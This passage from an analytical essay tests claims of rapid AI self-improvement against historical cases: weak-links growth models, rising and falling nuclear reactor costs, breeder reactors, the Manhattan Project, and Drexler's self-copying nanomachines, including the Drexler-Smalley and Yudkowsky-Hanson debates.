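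AI might reduce how much people have to learn before they can add anything new, which is one cause of the decline, but it can't remove the other cause, which is that the remaining ideas are harder to find. Aghion, Jones and Jones write in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that AI may solve a problem with the fishermen, "but it would not change what is in the pond". However, as in Eth and Davidson's toy model, a loop can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, provided the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. Allen's brake would have to outweigh that growth, and we can't judge from the drug figures whether it does, because they come from a different field.

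### Weak links

Even if AI agents never repeated themselves, the steps they couldn't do would limit how much they could speed up a project, as Amdahl's law describes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 90 go to coding, running experiments and analysing results. People spend the other ten deciding what to test and whether to believe the answer. If AI makes the 90 days of work instantaneous, the project still takes ten days, so it is only ten times faster.

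| Share of the work that becomes instantaneous | Days left | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1,000 times |

The table supports both sides, because it shows why impressive automation may produce a modest speed-up and why automating the last few tasks could matter more than automating all the earlier ones.

Economists apply the same reasoning to output. In a "weak-links" model, every task is necessary, and plenty of one can't make up for a lack of another. Such models set the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another, below one. If it is one half, total output Y is given by 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + 1/Y₃ and so on, where Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ are the outputs of separate tasks. With ten tasks that each produce 10 units, Y is 1. If nine of them become infinitely productive,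 Y rises only to 10, the same tenfold gain as in the research project.

This assumes that people keep doing the same tasks. Aghion and colleagues let them move to tasks that machines can't yet do, so each remaining task gets more workers. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks every year but never all of them, a fixed number of researchers can sustain steady exponential growth. For growth to explode, AI has to take over every task, and existing ideas must help the search for new ones more than they hinder it by using up the easy ones. If tasks could replace one another more easily, with an elasticity of one, automating a large enough share would be sufficient.

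Charles Jones, one of the three economists, points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers can do matrix calculations very quickly, but people still decide which ones are worth doing. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), an account of Jones's argument, adds that software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy. In a weak-links model, unlimited free software would therefore make the country only about 2 percent richer. But that calculation covers only what software does now. If free software could also do the work of accountants and engineers, it would affect far more than 2 percent of the economy.

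In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti try to estimate how fast this might happen by simulating an economy in which automation leads to more ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, American growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last weak links. These numbers are preliminary. The economists identified which tasks businesses automated each year by asking ChatGPT, a measurement they call "heroic".

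Their historical evidence partly supports the reply that AI will eventually supply the missing steps. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower. Most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks rather than from improving them at tasks they already did.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) adds two objections. The model spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies have strong reasons to work on the tasks that hold them back. It also lumps all ideas together, so it can't represent AI research that specifically improves AI. The second objection is a serious problem for using the dates of 2060 and 2075 to judge research escape. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by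 2040, against 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, largely because it forecasts earlier automation. Much of the disagreement is about when AI will take over the remaining tasks, which can't be determined from the arithmetic of weak links.

AI might also find a way around a slow step. Séb Krier's example, in Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, is India's drug companies, which in the 1990s got past bottlenecks in Western research and development by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture medicines. But this reshaped the industry only after years of trials, dealings with regulators and changes to institutions. And some steps are slow for physical reasons. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have made only modest gains in efficiency. The laws of thermodynamics limit how much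 electricity a plant can get from its heat, however intelligent its designer.

### What a single breakthrough would change

If an AI system could do every part of AI research as well as the best people, it would remove the bottlenecks that come from human judgement, and nobody would need to supervise thousands of agents. But it would still make the easiest discoveries first, leaving harder ones for later. Its developer would still buy chips from other companies, and hospitals would still have to reorganise their work to make full use of the results. If instead AI research did not get harder but still relied on human judgement, agents might still duplicate one another's work and wait for people to make decisions.

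However, the arguments can fail together. If AI learned to control robots well enough to build chip factories and power stations, it would supply many of the missing physical steps and make the company less dependent on suppliers. The company could also sell finished goods to customers who hadn't changed how they work. Because this one advance might defeat three of the four arguments, a sceptic who gives each an even chance of being right can't multiply the chances that each is wrong and conclude that AI has only a 6 percent chance of escaping the limits.

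## Nuclear power: whether experience made it cheaper

Nuclear power has better-documented costs than nanotechnology or expert systems, so it is a good test of whether building more of something makes it cheaper. The best-known forecast of cheap nuclear electricity came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who told science writers in 1954 that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter".

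In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Too Cheap to Meter*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock examines what Strauss meant. Some defenders of the industry say Strauss was thinking of fusion, which joins light atoms together and was then a secret research programme. Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. A few days after the speech, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning reactors that split atoms, and he repeated the forecast. But he had told the science writers that his predictions were personal, and power companies disliked them. The president of an electricity company in Cleveland called the idea a myth, because fuel accounted for only a small part of a customer's bill. Even free fuel would not make electricity cheap if the power station was expensive.

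Reactors now make about 10 percent of the world's electricity, according to the Centre for Independent Studies, an Australian think tank. Nuclear power's share reached almost 80 percent in France, peaked at 23 percent in the United States in 1995, and was only about 5 percent in China in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China May Overtake US as World's Top Nuclear Power Operator by 2030*. So nuclear power became a large industry, but not the cheap and universal one Strauss had in mind.

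### How a learning curve works

Planners usually express the hope of falling costs as a learning curve:

C(n) = C(1) × n⁻ᵇ

Here C(1) is the cost of the first plant, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b measures how quickly costs fall. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so the learning rate, the fraction saved per doubling, is 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. If the learning rate is 10 percent, b is about 0.15. If the first plant costs $5 billion, the second then costs $4.5 billion, the fourth $4.05 billion and the eighth about $3.65 billion. Each further 10 percent saving requires building twice as many plants as the one before.

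Large plants gain less from repetition than factory goods, partly because far fewer of them are built. France built 58 reactors of one general type, so its cumulative output doubled almost six times. At a learning rate of 10 percent, meaning that costs fall 10 percent with each doubling, the last reactor would have cost 54 percent as much as the first. A factory that makes a million solar panels doubles its cumulative output about 20 times, and at the same learning rate its last panel would cost 12 percent as much as its first.

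Reactor builders may also save less than factories do with each doubling of cumulative output. Factory workers repeat the same steps every day with the same machines, while a reactor takes years to build, on different ground from the last one and often with new crews and suppliers. Engineers may not find out what went wrong with one plant until their company has half-built the next.

Planners have nevertheless kept assuming that costs will fall. *Too cheap to meter?* (2026), an analysis of future fusion costs, cites past learning rates of 2 to 15 percent for ordinary reactors, depending on country and design, but notes that other researchers have found negative rates. It also cites a survey in which experts thought rates of 8 to 20 percent were feasible for fusion plants, though nobody has yet built a commercial one.

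### What happened to costs

France had a single national buyer, Électricité de France (EDF), and a government that kept the rules stable, which should have helped it learn to build reactors more cheaply. In *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000*, Grubler (2009) estimated what France's 58 reactors had cost. No figures for individual reactors were public, so he started with EDF's total construction spending in each year. He assumed that spending on a reactor rises to a peak and then falls, and used this pattern to spread each year's total over the capacity under construction.

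His best estimate is that the cost per kilowatt rose about 3.4-fold after inflation, from roughly 4,200 francs in the mid-1970s to 14,500 for the last four reactors. He tried 24 sets of assumptions, and the rise was similar under all the plausible ones. Average construction time doubled from 63 months for the first six reactors to 126 for the last four, while running costs stayed flat.

In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015) re-examined the French programme's costs using figures from an official audit published in 2012. They concluded that earlier studies had overestimated the rise in costs. They agreed that larger reactors had cost more, but found that costs fell with experience among reactors of the same size and type.

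American costs rose much faster. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, examined the overnight costs of 107 plants, which are construction costs excluding interest. They found a learning rate of minus 115 percent, meaning that costs more than doubled each time total US capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four most common standard designs, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

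A negative learning rate shows that any savings from experience were too small to offset the rise in costs from everything else. It doesn't show that experience made builders worse, because the formula attributes every change in cost to the number of plants built, even though wages, safety rules and designs also changed while the country was building them.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, argued that researchers had paid too much attention to France and the United States. They collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors ever built. Costs had risen unusually fast in the United States and more mildly in most other countries, but had fallen continuously in South Korea. According to a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, where two of the three worked, South Korea started by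 importing large foreign reactors, skipped the experimental stage, and had a single company that designed, built, owned and ran every plant. The study concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

The paper drew two published replies. In one of them, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, made several objections:

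- Overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of the real cost and grows when construction takes longer.
- The South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and no independent body had audited them.
- Every other country in the study had rising costs in the modern era.
- The early American reactors, whose costs did fall, were too small and too different to tell us much about later ones.
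- The French audit left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs.

The last objection also applies to Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, who used the same audit. *Apples and oranges* (Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip, 2017), the original team's reply, argues that their critics confused different quantities. For example, a plant can go far over its budget and still cost less than the plant before it, so frequent overruns do not prove that costs are rising.

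Both sides have a point about whether to count interest. Overnight cost is the better measure of whether builders are learning, because it doesn't change with interest rates, but customers have to pay the interest too, so total cost better shows whether nuclear power became cheap. On either measure, South Korea is the only one of the seven countries with a long modern decline, and the evidence for it comes from the company that built the plants.

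### Why costs rose

Regulation is usually blamed for the rising cost of nuclear plants, and the best evidence for this comes from plants that were under construction in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC then imposed new safety requirements on these plants, and builders had to redo finished work. Using data from Lovering and colleagues, Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the median plant affected cost 2.8 times as much as earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

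However, American costs were rising before the accident. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 percent of the country's nuclear project cancellations came before it. Costs also rose in France despite stable rules.

Two studies estimate regulation's share. Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attribute about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff and inspections interrupting work on site. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two detailed cost estimates from 1987 for the same American reactor. One described a well-run project that took 72 months, and the other a typical project that took 98 months and cost $1.31 billion more, including interest.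 In the paper's model, designers and managers account for 41 percent of the difference, subcontractors for 26 percent, the regulator for 22 percent and equipment suppliers for 11 percent.

These shares are rough estimates. The subcontractors' share rises from 26 to 38 percent if Forsyth and colleagues assume slightly less skilled subcontractors. Both studies may also understate the effect of regulation, because a safety rule can lead designers to choose thicker walls, and the cost then counts as a design decision. Even with a generous allowance for this, regulation would leave much of the increase unexplained.

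Much of the rest came from poor organisation. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that 72 percent of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987 came from engineering, supervision, temporary buildings and other support rather than from the plant itself. Interviews with workers suggested they were unproductive for 75 percent of scheduled hours, mostly because managers did not get tools, materials and crews to the right place at the right time.

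Lost skills are a plausible cause of trouble in recent projects. American builders started no new plants between the Three Mile Island accident and 2009. When they began again in Georgia and South Carolina, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assumed. The South Carolina owners abandoned their project in 2017 after spending $9 billion. But lost skills can't explain the trouble in the 1970s, when the industry was busier than ever.

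Changing designs explain more of what happened in France. EDF began with a design from the American company Westinghouse. It then moved to larger reactors, which engineers expected to be cheaper per kilowatt, and gradually replaced American features with French ones. Grubler found that more complicated sites, longer construction and technical problems raised costs by more than the larger size saved. The last design, entirely French, was the most expensive. This fits Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's finding that builders learned as long as the design stayed the same. The American evidence contradicts this finding less clearly than it might seem to, because two American plants with the same reactor could differ in almost everything around it.

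Slow construction also increases interest costs. The table shows how much interest adds to the overnight cost if a builder borrows all the money and spends it evenly over the construction period.

| Construction time | Interest rate of 3.5% | Interest rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 11% | 35% |
| 12 years | 24% | 87% |

A builder that is both slow and forced to borrow at high interest rates therefore pays far more for the same plant. But interest can't explain rising overnight costs, which exclude it.

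Finally, demand was weaker than planners expected. In 1973 a French government commission forecast that the country would use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used only 430. EDF had too many reactors and cut its orders sharply after 1981. Weak demand gives builders fewer later plants on which to use what they have learned, though it doesn't directly make a half-built reactor more expensive.

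### China's reactors

If these explanations are right, a country with growing demand, cheap loans, stable rules and few designs should be able to keep costs down. China comes closest to meeting these conditions. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* that China's overnight costs halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly stable since. From roughly the 1960s to the 2000s, American costs rose about tenfold and French costs at least doubled. French costs have continued to rise, and in 2025 the national auditor put the cost of the newest reactor, Flamanville 3, at more than $10 per watt.

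In the talk *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Shangwei Liu puts the Chinese figure at $1.80 to $2.50 per watt. He collected the costs from news reports, statistical yearbooks and environmental assessments, then removed interest, assuming a rate of 3.5 percent. As with the South Korean data, nobody has independently audited these costs.

Liu tested whether experience explained the low costs and found little sign that it did. Construction companies got faster at building the structures as they built more of them, but the companies installing the equipment got slower, probably because the equipment kept changing. When China built two identical reactors side by side, the second did not take significantly less time than the first. One family of reactors did get cheaper as more were built, but Liu can't separate the effect of experience from other changes that happened at the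 same time.

Liu thinks the main cause was the replacement of foreign suppliers with Chinese ones. Plants cost less when a higher share of their parts and labour was domestic, and some Chinese components cost half as much as imports. The link between domestic share and plant cost is only a correlation, and much else in China was changing as that share rose. Liu also notes that a Chinese reactor that costs about $2 per watt at home costs twice as much in Pakistan. The design is the same, so the saving must depend largely on conditions in China.

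State support also matters. In *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*, Nye points to steady policy and cheap capital for state-owned developers. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026) counted 36 Chinese reactors under construction and put the average building time in China at about six years, compared with nine worldwide.

So costs do not have to rise. But China lowered them by building up an industry around the reactors, not just by building the same design many times. A country that orders a few plants and relies on experience alone to lower costs is unlikely to get the same result.

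### A reactor that makes its own fuel

Learning from experience is a weak feedback loop. The nuclear industry also had a much more direct one, the breeder reactor. Most natural uranium is uranium-238, which can't sustain a chain reaction. A breeder reactor turns it into plutonium, which can, and makes more plutonium than it burns. *Source of the idea of the breeder reactor and a brief history* gives a typical breeding ratio of 1.2 to 1.3 atoms of new fuel made for each atom used.

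The doubling time is how long a breeder must run at full power to double its stock of fuel. Suppose the reactor and its fuel plants hold five tonnes of plutonium, and the reactor burns one tonne a year with a breeding ratio of 1.25. It gains a quarter of a tonne a year, so after 20 years it has enough for a second reactor. After another 20 years, the two reactors have enough for two more. The number of reactors that breeders could fuel would grow exponentially, without more of the rare kind of uranium.

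According to *The History and Status of Fast Breeder Reactor Programs*, by Ramana, Schneider and von Hippel, six countries pursued breeder reactors because planners assumed that uranium was scarce, or soon would be, and that breeders would quickly become competitive. EDF expected to have 20 of them by 2000. Governments spent more than $50 billion on developing them.

The physics worked, but uranium stayed plentiful and cheap. Breeders were also expensive and awkward. Most use liquid sodium as a coolant, and sodium burns on contact with air. France's large breeder, Superphénix, cost about 65 billion francs over its life. EDF built all 58 of its ordinary reactors, which together had about 55 times the capacity of Superphénix, for around 480 billion francs.

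By Grubler's totals for those 58 reactors, fuel made up about 26 percent of what the French programme had cost by 2000, including research, construction and money set aside for waste. Even if breeders had eliminated the whole fuel bill, a 90 percent rise in construction costs would have cancelled the saving. The actual saving would have been smaller, because extracting plutonium from used fuel and making it into new fuel also costs money.

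India is still working on breeders, and in April Pereira (2026) praised one of its reactors in *While the World Watched Iran, India Quietly Made a Nuclear Breakthrough*. Breeders produce more fuel than they use, but there is currently no shortage of fuel. They could still become worthwhile if uranium gets much more expensive.

This suggests that a loop helps mainly when it produces the input that is scarce. Cheaper fuel from the breeder would have saved something, but the industry lacked cheap, well-run construction, which plutonium did not provide. In China, each round of building helped domestic suppliers take on more difficult components, which provided the cheaper components that the next round needed.

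### The chain reaction and the bomb

The chain reaction that Yudkowsky uses as a model for self-improving AI passes the same test. Splitting an atom releases the neutrons needed to split the next one, so the reaction in Fermi's pile could keep growing without other outside input. Every nuclear power station contains a chain reaction that operators hold steady, but how well the reaction works has never made the concrete around it cheaper.

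Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns the analogy into a formula. He defines a reproduction number for AI research:

R = χa/σ

In this formula, a is how much a small gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could make research 3 percent more productive, half of that benefit survives, and further progress becomes 1 percent harder. Then R is 0.5 × 3 / 1, or 1.5. Small improvements lead to larger ones if R is above one, but their effects die away if it is below one. Extra researchers or chips can speed up AI development without changing R, so fast progress alone doesn't show whether R is above one.

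AI research differs from the pile in two ways. An AI discovery may use up an easy idea and leave harder ones, whereas a neutron doesn't make the next atom harder to split. Burtsev shows that a loop's R can therefore rise above one for a while and then fall back below it. AI research also has a much longer delay. In Burtsev's model, an extra gain can grow at most R-fold in each cycle of developing a new system, however fast the research goes. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, the gain needs almost two years to double.

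The Chicago pile was part of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The project cost about $2 billion at the time and went from the first chain reaction to a working weapon in less than three years. The government paid for several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would work. When copper for electromagnets was scarce, the project borrowed thousands of tonnes of silver from the US Treasury instead.

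The Manhattan Project didn't face ordinary cost limits because the government wanted a few bombs badly enough to pay almost anything for them. An electricity company, by contrast, needs a product that millions of people can afford. Money didn't remove every delay, since the plants that separated uranium took more than two years to build and produce enough for one bomb. A government that wanted a very capable AI system urgently enough could spend in the same way, but that would be little evidence that businesses could afford to use it.

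### Where the comparison with AI holds

Applied to AI, the breeder's rule implies that the value of adding AI researchers depends on what limits research. Suppose a company's AI systems can design 10,000 useful experiments a week, but it has only enough chips to run 100. Adding more AI researchers would help little, just as adding plutonium helps little when uranium is cheap. They would help much more if the company had spare chips and too few good ideas.

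The plutonium a breeder reactor produces can't reduce the amount of concrete in a power station, but AI researchers might make each experiment cheaper, as Eth and Davidson argue. A loop that produces research can therefore relieve shortages of other inputs, at least where better methods can substitute for them. This makes the breeder's failure weaker evidence against self-improving AI than it first appears.

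Software also avoids most of the problems that reactor builders had, because copies are identical and improvements reach them quickly. French engineers waited at least five years to see a new reactor finished, and by then EDF had ordered many more. But large training runs are few and expensive, and each one usually differs from the last, so developers may get less practice at them than the speed of ordinary software work suggests.

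The comparison holds best for the data centres and power stations behind AI. Companies build them on site, pay for them long before the sites earn anything, and can lose time to redesigns, late equipment or local opposition. Data centres are simpler than reactors and companies build far more of them, so their costs need not rise as those of American reactors did. But a company that borrows to meet ten years of expected growth in demand can still build too much, as EDF did, even if its AI systems keep improving.

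## Nanotechnology: a self-copying machine that was never built

Breeder reactors worked, although the nuclear industry was not short of the fuel they made. The most ambitious plans for nanotechnology centred on a machine that has never existed, which was supposed to build things out of molecules, including copies of itself.

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler set out the idea in *Molecular engineering* (1981). Chipmakers pattern a large piece of material and so handle atoms only in bulk, whereas living cells build from molecules. The ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, contains more than 50 different proteins and can assemble itself from loose parts in a test tube. Drexler proposed that engineers first design new proteins as machine parts. Protein machines would need water and moderate temperatures, so engineers would use them to build a second generation from rigid materials that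 could work without either. These machines would hold a reactive molecule at the end of an arm and press it against a chosen spot until a chemical bond formed, a process now called mechanosynthesis.

In 1981 nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold, which seemed to rule out designing new ones, the first step in Drexler's plan. Drexler answered that engineers need only some proteins that fold predictably, not a theory that covers all of them. He was right. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, but nobody has used proteins to build the rigid machines Drexler proposed.

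Drexler also explained that if such machines ran automatically, the labour cost of production, and of making more production equipment, could approach zero.

### What the replication arithmetic leaves out

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) made the machine famous under the name "assembler". Freitas and Merkle reprint the book's best-known calculation in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). Drexler estimated that an assembler, including its arms, instruction tape and small computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, and he rounded this up to a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, it could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

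In ten hours, one machine could make 36 copies of itself. If the copies also make copies, the number of machines doubles 36 times, to more than 68 billion (2³⁶). Together they would weigh only about 1.4 milligrams, because each would contain only a billion carbon atoms. Their total mass would reach a tonne after a little more than 18 hours, which fits Drexler's remark that it would take less than a day.

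The multiplication is correct, but it includes only time. Drexler himself wrote that assemblers would need materials, energy and instructions. A tonne of machines needs at least a tonne of suitable molecules. In a later version that Freitas and Merkle describe, the machines float in a special chemical bath. Somebody would have to keep filling the bath, so the supply of chemicals from industry would eventually limit how fast the machines could copy themselves.

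The machines would also eventually have to copy themselves more slowly to avoid overheating. Suppose that building a kilogram of machines gives off 10 million joules, roughly a third of the heat from burning a kilogram of coal. Growing from half a tonne to a tonne in 1,000 seconds would then release heat at five megawatts, about as much as 2,500 electric kettles. Ten doublings later, in under three hours, the machines would be giving off more heat than a large nuclear reactor.

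Errors are harder to deal with. A machine that misplaces one atom in a million would put a thousand mistakes into every copy. In 1981 Drexler proposed inspection, which cuts the error rate to roughly the raw rate multiplied by the share of mistakes that inspection misses. If an arm makes one mistake in 10,000 and inspection misses one mistake in 100,000, each copy contains about one misplaced atom. Cells in some species do even better, making about one error in 100 billion steps when they copy DNA. The table shows how much it matters if some copies don't work, assuming that faulty copies do no harm and working ones never wear out.

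| Share of copies that work | Growth per 1,000 seconds | Machines after ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 times | 68.7 billion |
| 90% | 1.9 times | 10.8 billion |
| 50% | 1.5 times | 2.2 million |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 31 |

Growth is still exponential in every row, but in the last row it is slow. If machines do wear out, each one has to make more than one working copy in its lifetime for the population to grow. Fermi's pile had to pass the same threshold with neutrons.

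The assembler's speed is also an assumption. Drexler pointed out that a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules a second, but it repeats one reaction, whereas an assembler would have to perform many different reactions in the right order.

Drexler later moved away from free-floating machines. *Nanosystems* (1992), his technical book, describes a desktop factory in which tiny devices join molecules into parts and larger devices join the parts into products. Freitas and Merkle quote his estimate that if every stage combined a thousand pieces from the stage before, building a car from molecules would take only ten stages. A factory can have pipes for feedstock and cooling, which deals with some of the difficulties, but the design still needs very reliable chemistry.

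### Drexler against Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought the chemistry was impossible. In 2001 he argued that an assembler would need many "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction, that the fingers would be too fat to fit in the space, and that atoms would stick to them. He and Drexler debated the question in four letters, which appear in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

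Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours and so don't need to be held one by one. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes, writing that they work in water and so can't make silicon crystals, steel or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. If the assembler worked without water, he argued, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that no one had found in centuries. Drexler answered that machines, rather than random motion in a liquid, would bring the molecules together and would keep apart any that might react in unwanted ways. He added that chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond in solution or from vapour.

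In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He suspected that the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list". He also complained that talk of self-copying robots had "scared our children".

Smalley's argument about water was weak. Drexler's 1981 paper had already proposed second-generation machines to get around the problem, and in a 2004 letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, he said he had found no scientist willing to endorse the argument. The argument about the short list of reactions was much stronger. An assembler that can reliably perform only three reactions can't copy itself unless those three are enough to make every part, and only experiments could show how long the list was.

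The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), an independent review requested by Congress, found that molecules could already assemble themselves into useful materials and simple devices. It concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency of the factories Drexler proposed. The calculations used accepted science, but the tools needed to build such a factory did not exist, and showing that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to make it. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and to modern studies of space elevators. Space rockets have since been built and space elevators have not, so the comparison doesn't favour either side. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations.

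### Where the name and the money went

By then "nanotechnology" mostly meant something else. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. His budget proposed raising federal spending on the field from $270 million to $495 million in a year, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. The initiative received $422 million in 2001, as McCullagh reports in *Big Bucks for Small Technology*, and President Bush requested $847 million for 2004.

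The initiative defined nanotechnology by size, as work at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), where matter behaves in new and useful ways. Under that definition, a coating with unusually small particles qualifies as easily as a machine. The initiative coordinated agencies that each funded their own projects, as the National Research Council explains, and had no research budget of its own. Drexler had told Smalley that uncoordinated science projects would never produce a molecular factory.

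Smalley was one of the initiative's leading supporters, and Baum writes that Smalley thought frightening stories about nanotechnology threatened public support for it. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, goes further, saying that Smalley attacked assemblers because he was worried about government funding. That may have been his motive, but it doesn't affect whether he was right about the chemistry.

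The materials research did produce useful things. *A Progress Check* mentions the fatty nanoparticles that carry the active ingredient of mRNA vaccines into the body. Drexler eventually gave up the word "nanotechnology", and in *Radical Abundance* (2013) he called his subject "atomically precise manufacturing".

### Why nobody built one

Drexler blames institutions more than physical limits. He told Smalley that the "dangerous illusion" that his goal was infeasible had held back American progress, and by 2013 he was arguing that officials had deliberately steered the federal programme away from it. He also thought progress was better than it looked, because chemists and biologists, whose work went by other names, had gone from making precise structures of hundreds of atoms to making ones of many millions.

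The engineer J. Storrs Hall gives nanotechnology a large role in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* introduces his view that the technology could raise growth far above past trends. Hall argues more broadly that when money comes from one central source, well-connected insiders can more easily take control of a field, and they resist outside ideas. On this account, public funding made assemblers less likely because it gave established scientists a reason to claim the name "nanotechnology" and push out the people who had invented it.

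The funding history supports part of this. But American funding politics can't explain why no other country and no private company built an assembler, or why nobody came close in the roughly 14 years between *Engines of Creation* and the initiative. The diverted money might not have gone to assemblers anyway. A critic quoted in the Foresight Institute's *The nanotechnology we were promised* suggested that without the broad use of the name, the funding might not have existed.

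Technical difficulty explains more, and recent experiments show how much of it remains. In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* using a kind of scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can image and move single atoms, to place pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. They then added more carbon, bond by bond, to build short chains. They wrote that earlier researchers had performed single operations of this kind but had not assembled extended structures. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* reported adding carbon atoms to a clean silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it, at chosen positions.

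These results count against Smalley, since the reactions took place without enzymes or water. They also show that his list was still short 23 years later. Drexler's machine was supposed to place a billion atoms in 1,000 seconds. A reader commenting on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recalls that in 1995 Drexler expected complete assemblers by 2026, and that he came last when someone scored seven futurists on their forecasts for that year. Robin Hanson's 2013 guess has held up better so far. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, he estimated that the field had come 10 to 30 percent of the way to full nanotechnology in 27 years, saw no sign of acceleration, and expected the rest to take one to three centuries.

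Difficulty alone doesn't stop a technology if people keep paying for the attempt, but self-copying nanomachines lacked useful intermediate products to attract that money. Freitas and Merkle say it makes little economic sense to build a large self-copying factory that spends 2 to 20 years growing before it sells anything, because investors want their money back in three to five years and the factory might be almost obsolete by the time it opened. They think nanoscale machines would avoid this problem by multiplying a millionfold within days, but that helps only once the first one exists. Until then, an investor faces the same long wait without knowing when it will end.

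Some steps towards an assembler could pay for themselves. Companies wanted designed proteins for medicines, and laboratories wanted better microscopes. But that income would not necessarily fund the next step, because a firm that sells medicines has good reason to spend its profits on more medicines.

### Could the first project outgrow everyone else?

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson debated what would happen if somebody did build a self-copying machine. Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* begins with a case in which a hundred groups are racing to build one, and the winner finishes a week before the others. By one published estimate, some kinds of replicator could spread across the Earth in two days, so a week's lead looks like plenty of time.

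He then gives reasons to doubt it. Copying machines are not weapons, and the winners would still have to design anything they wanted to use. More importantly, a machine can be partly self-copying. It might make 50, 90 or 99 percent of its own parts and still need an expensive computer chip from outside. Rivals would be at similar stages, with factories almost as good, so there might be no point at which one country suddenly had replication and the others didn't.

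The missing 1 percent can limit growth. If every new machine needs one bought chip, and the supply of those chips grows by 30 percent a year, the number of machines can't grow faster than 30 percent a year in the long run, even if each machine could make the rest of a copy in 17 minutes.

Yudkowsky was therefore willing to believe that nanotechnology could develop gradually. He worried more about combining it with computer emulations of human minds. If the emulations ran 10,000 times faster than people, a lead of 50 minutes would give them almost a year of extra research, which they could use to make themselves even faster. A laboratory result that makes something 50 percent better is only a news item when every improvement needs a new factory, but it might cause a military crisis if a country could rebuild everything at once.

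Hanson, who warned against dreams of self-sufficiency in the same debate, replied that more automation wouldn't necessarily mean more local production, because different groups might each automate the part they did best and ship the results to one another. Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably increase gradually, but pointed out that computers don't send their hard calculations to distant specialised chips, even though sending data costs almost nothing. Hanson replied that nobody knew which way manufacturing would change.

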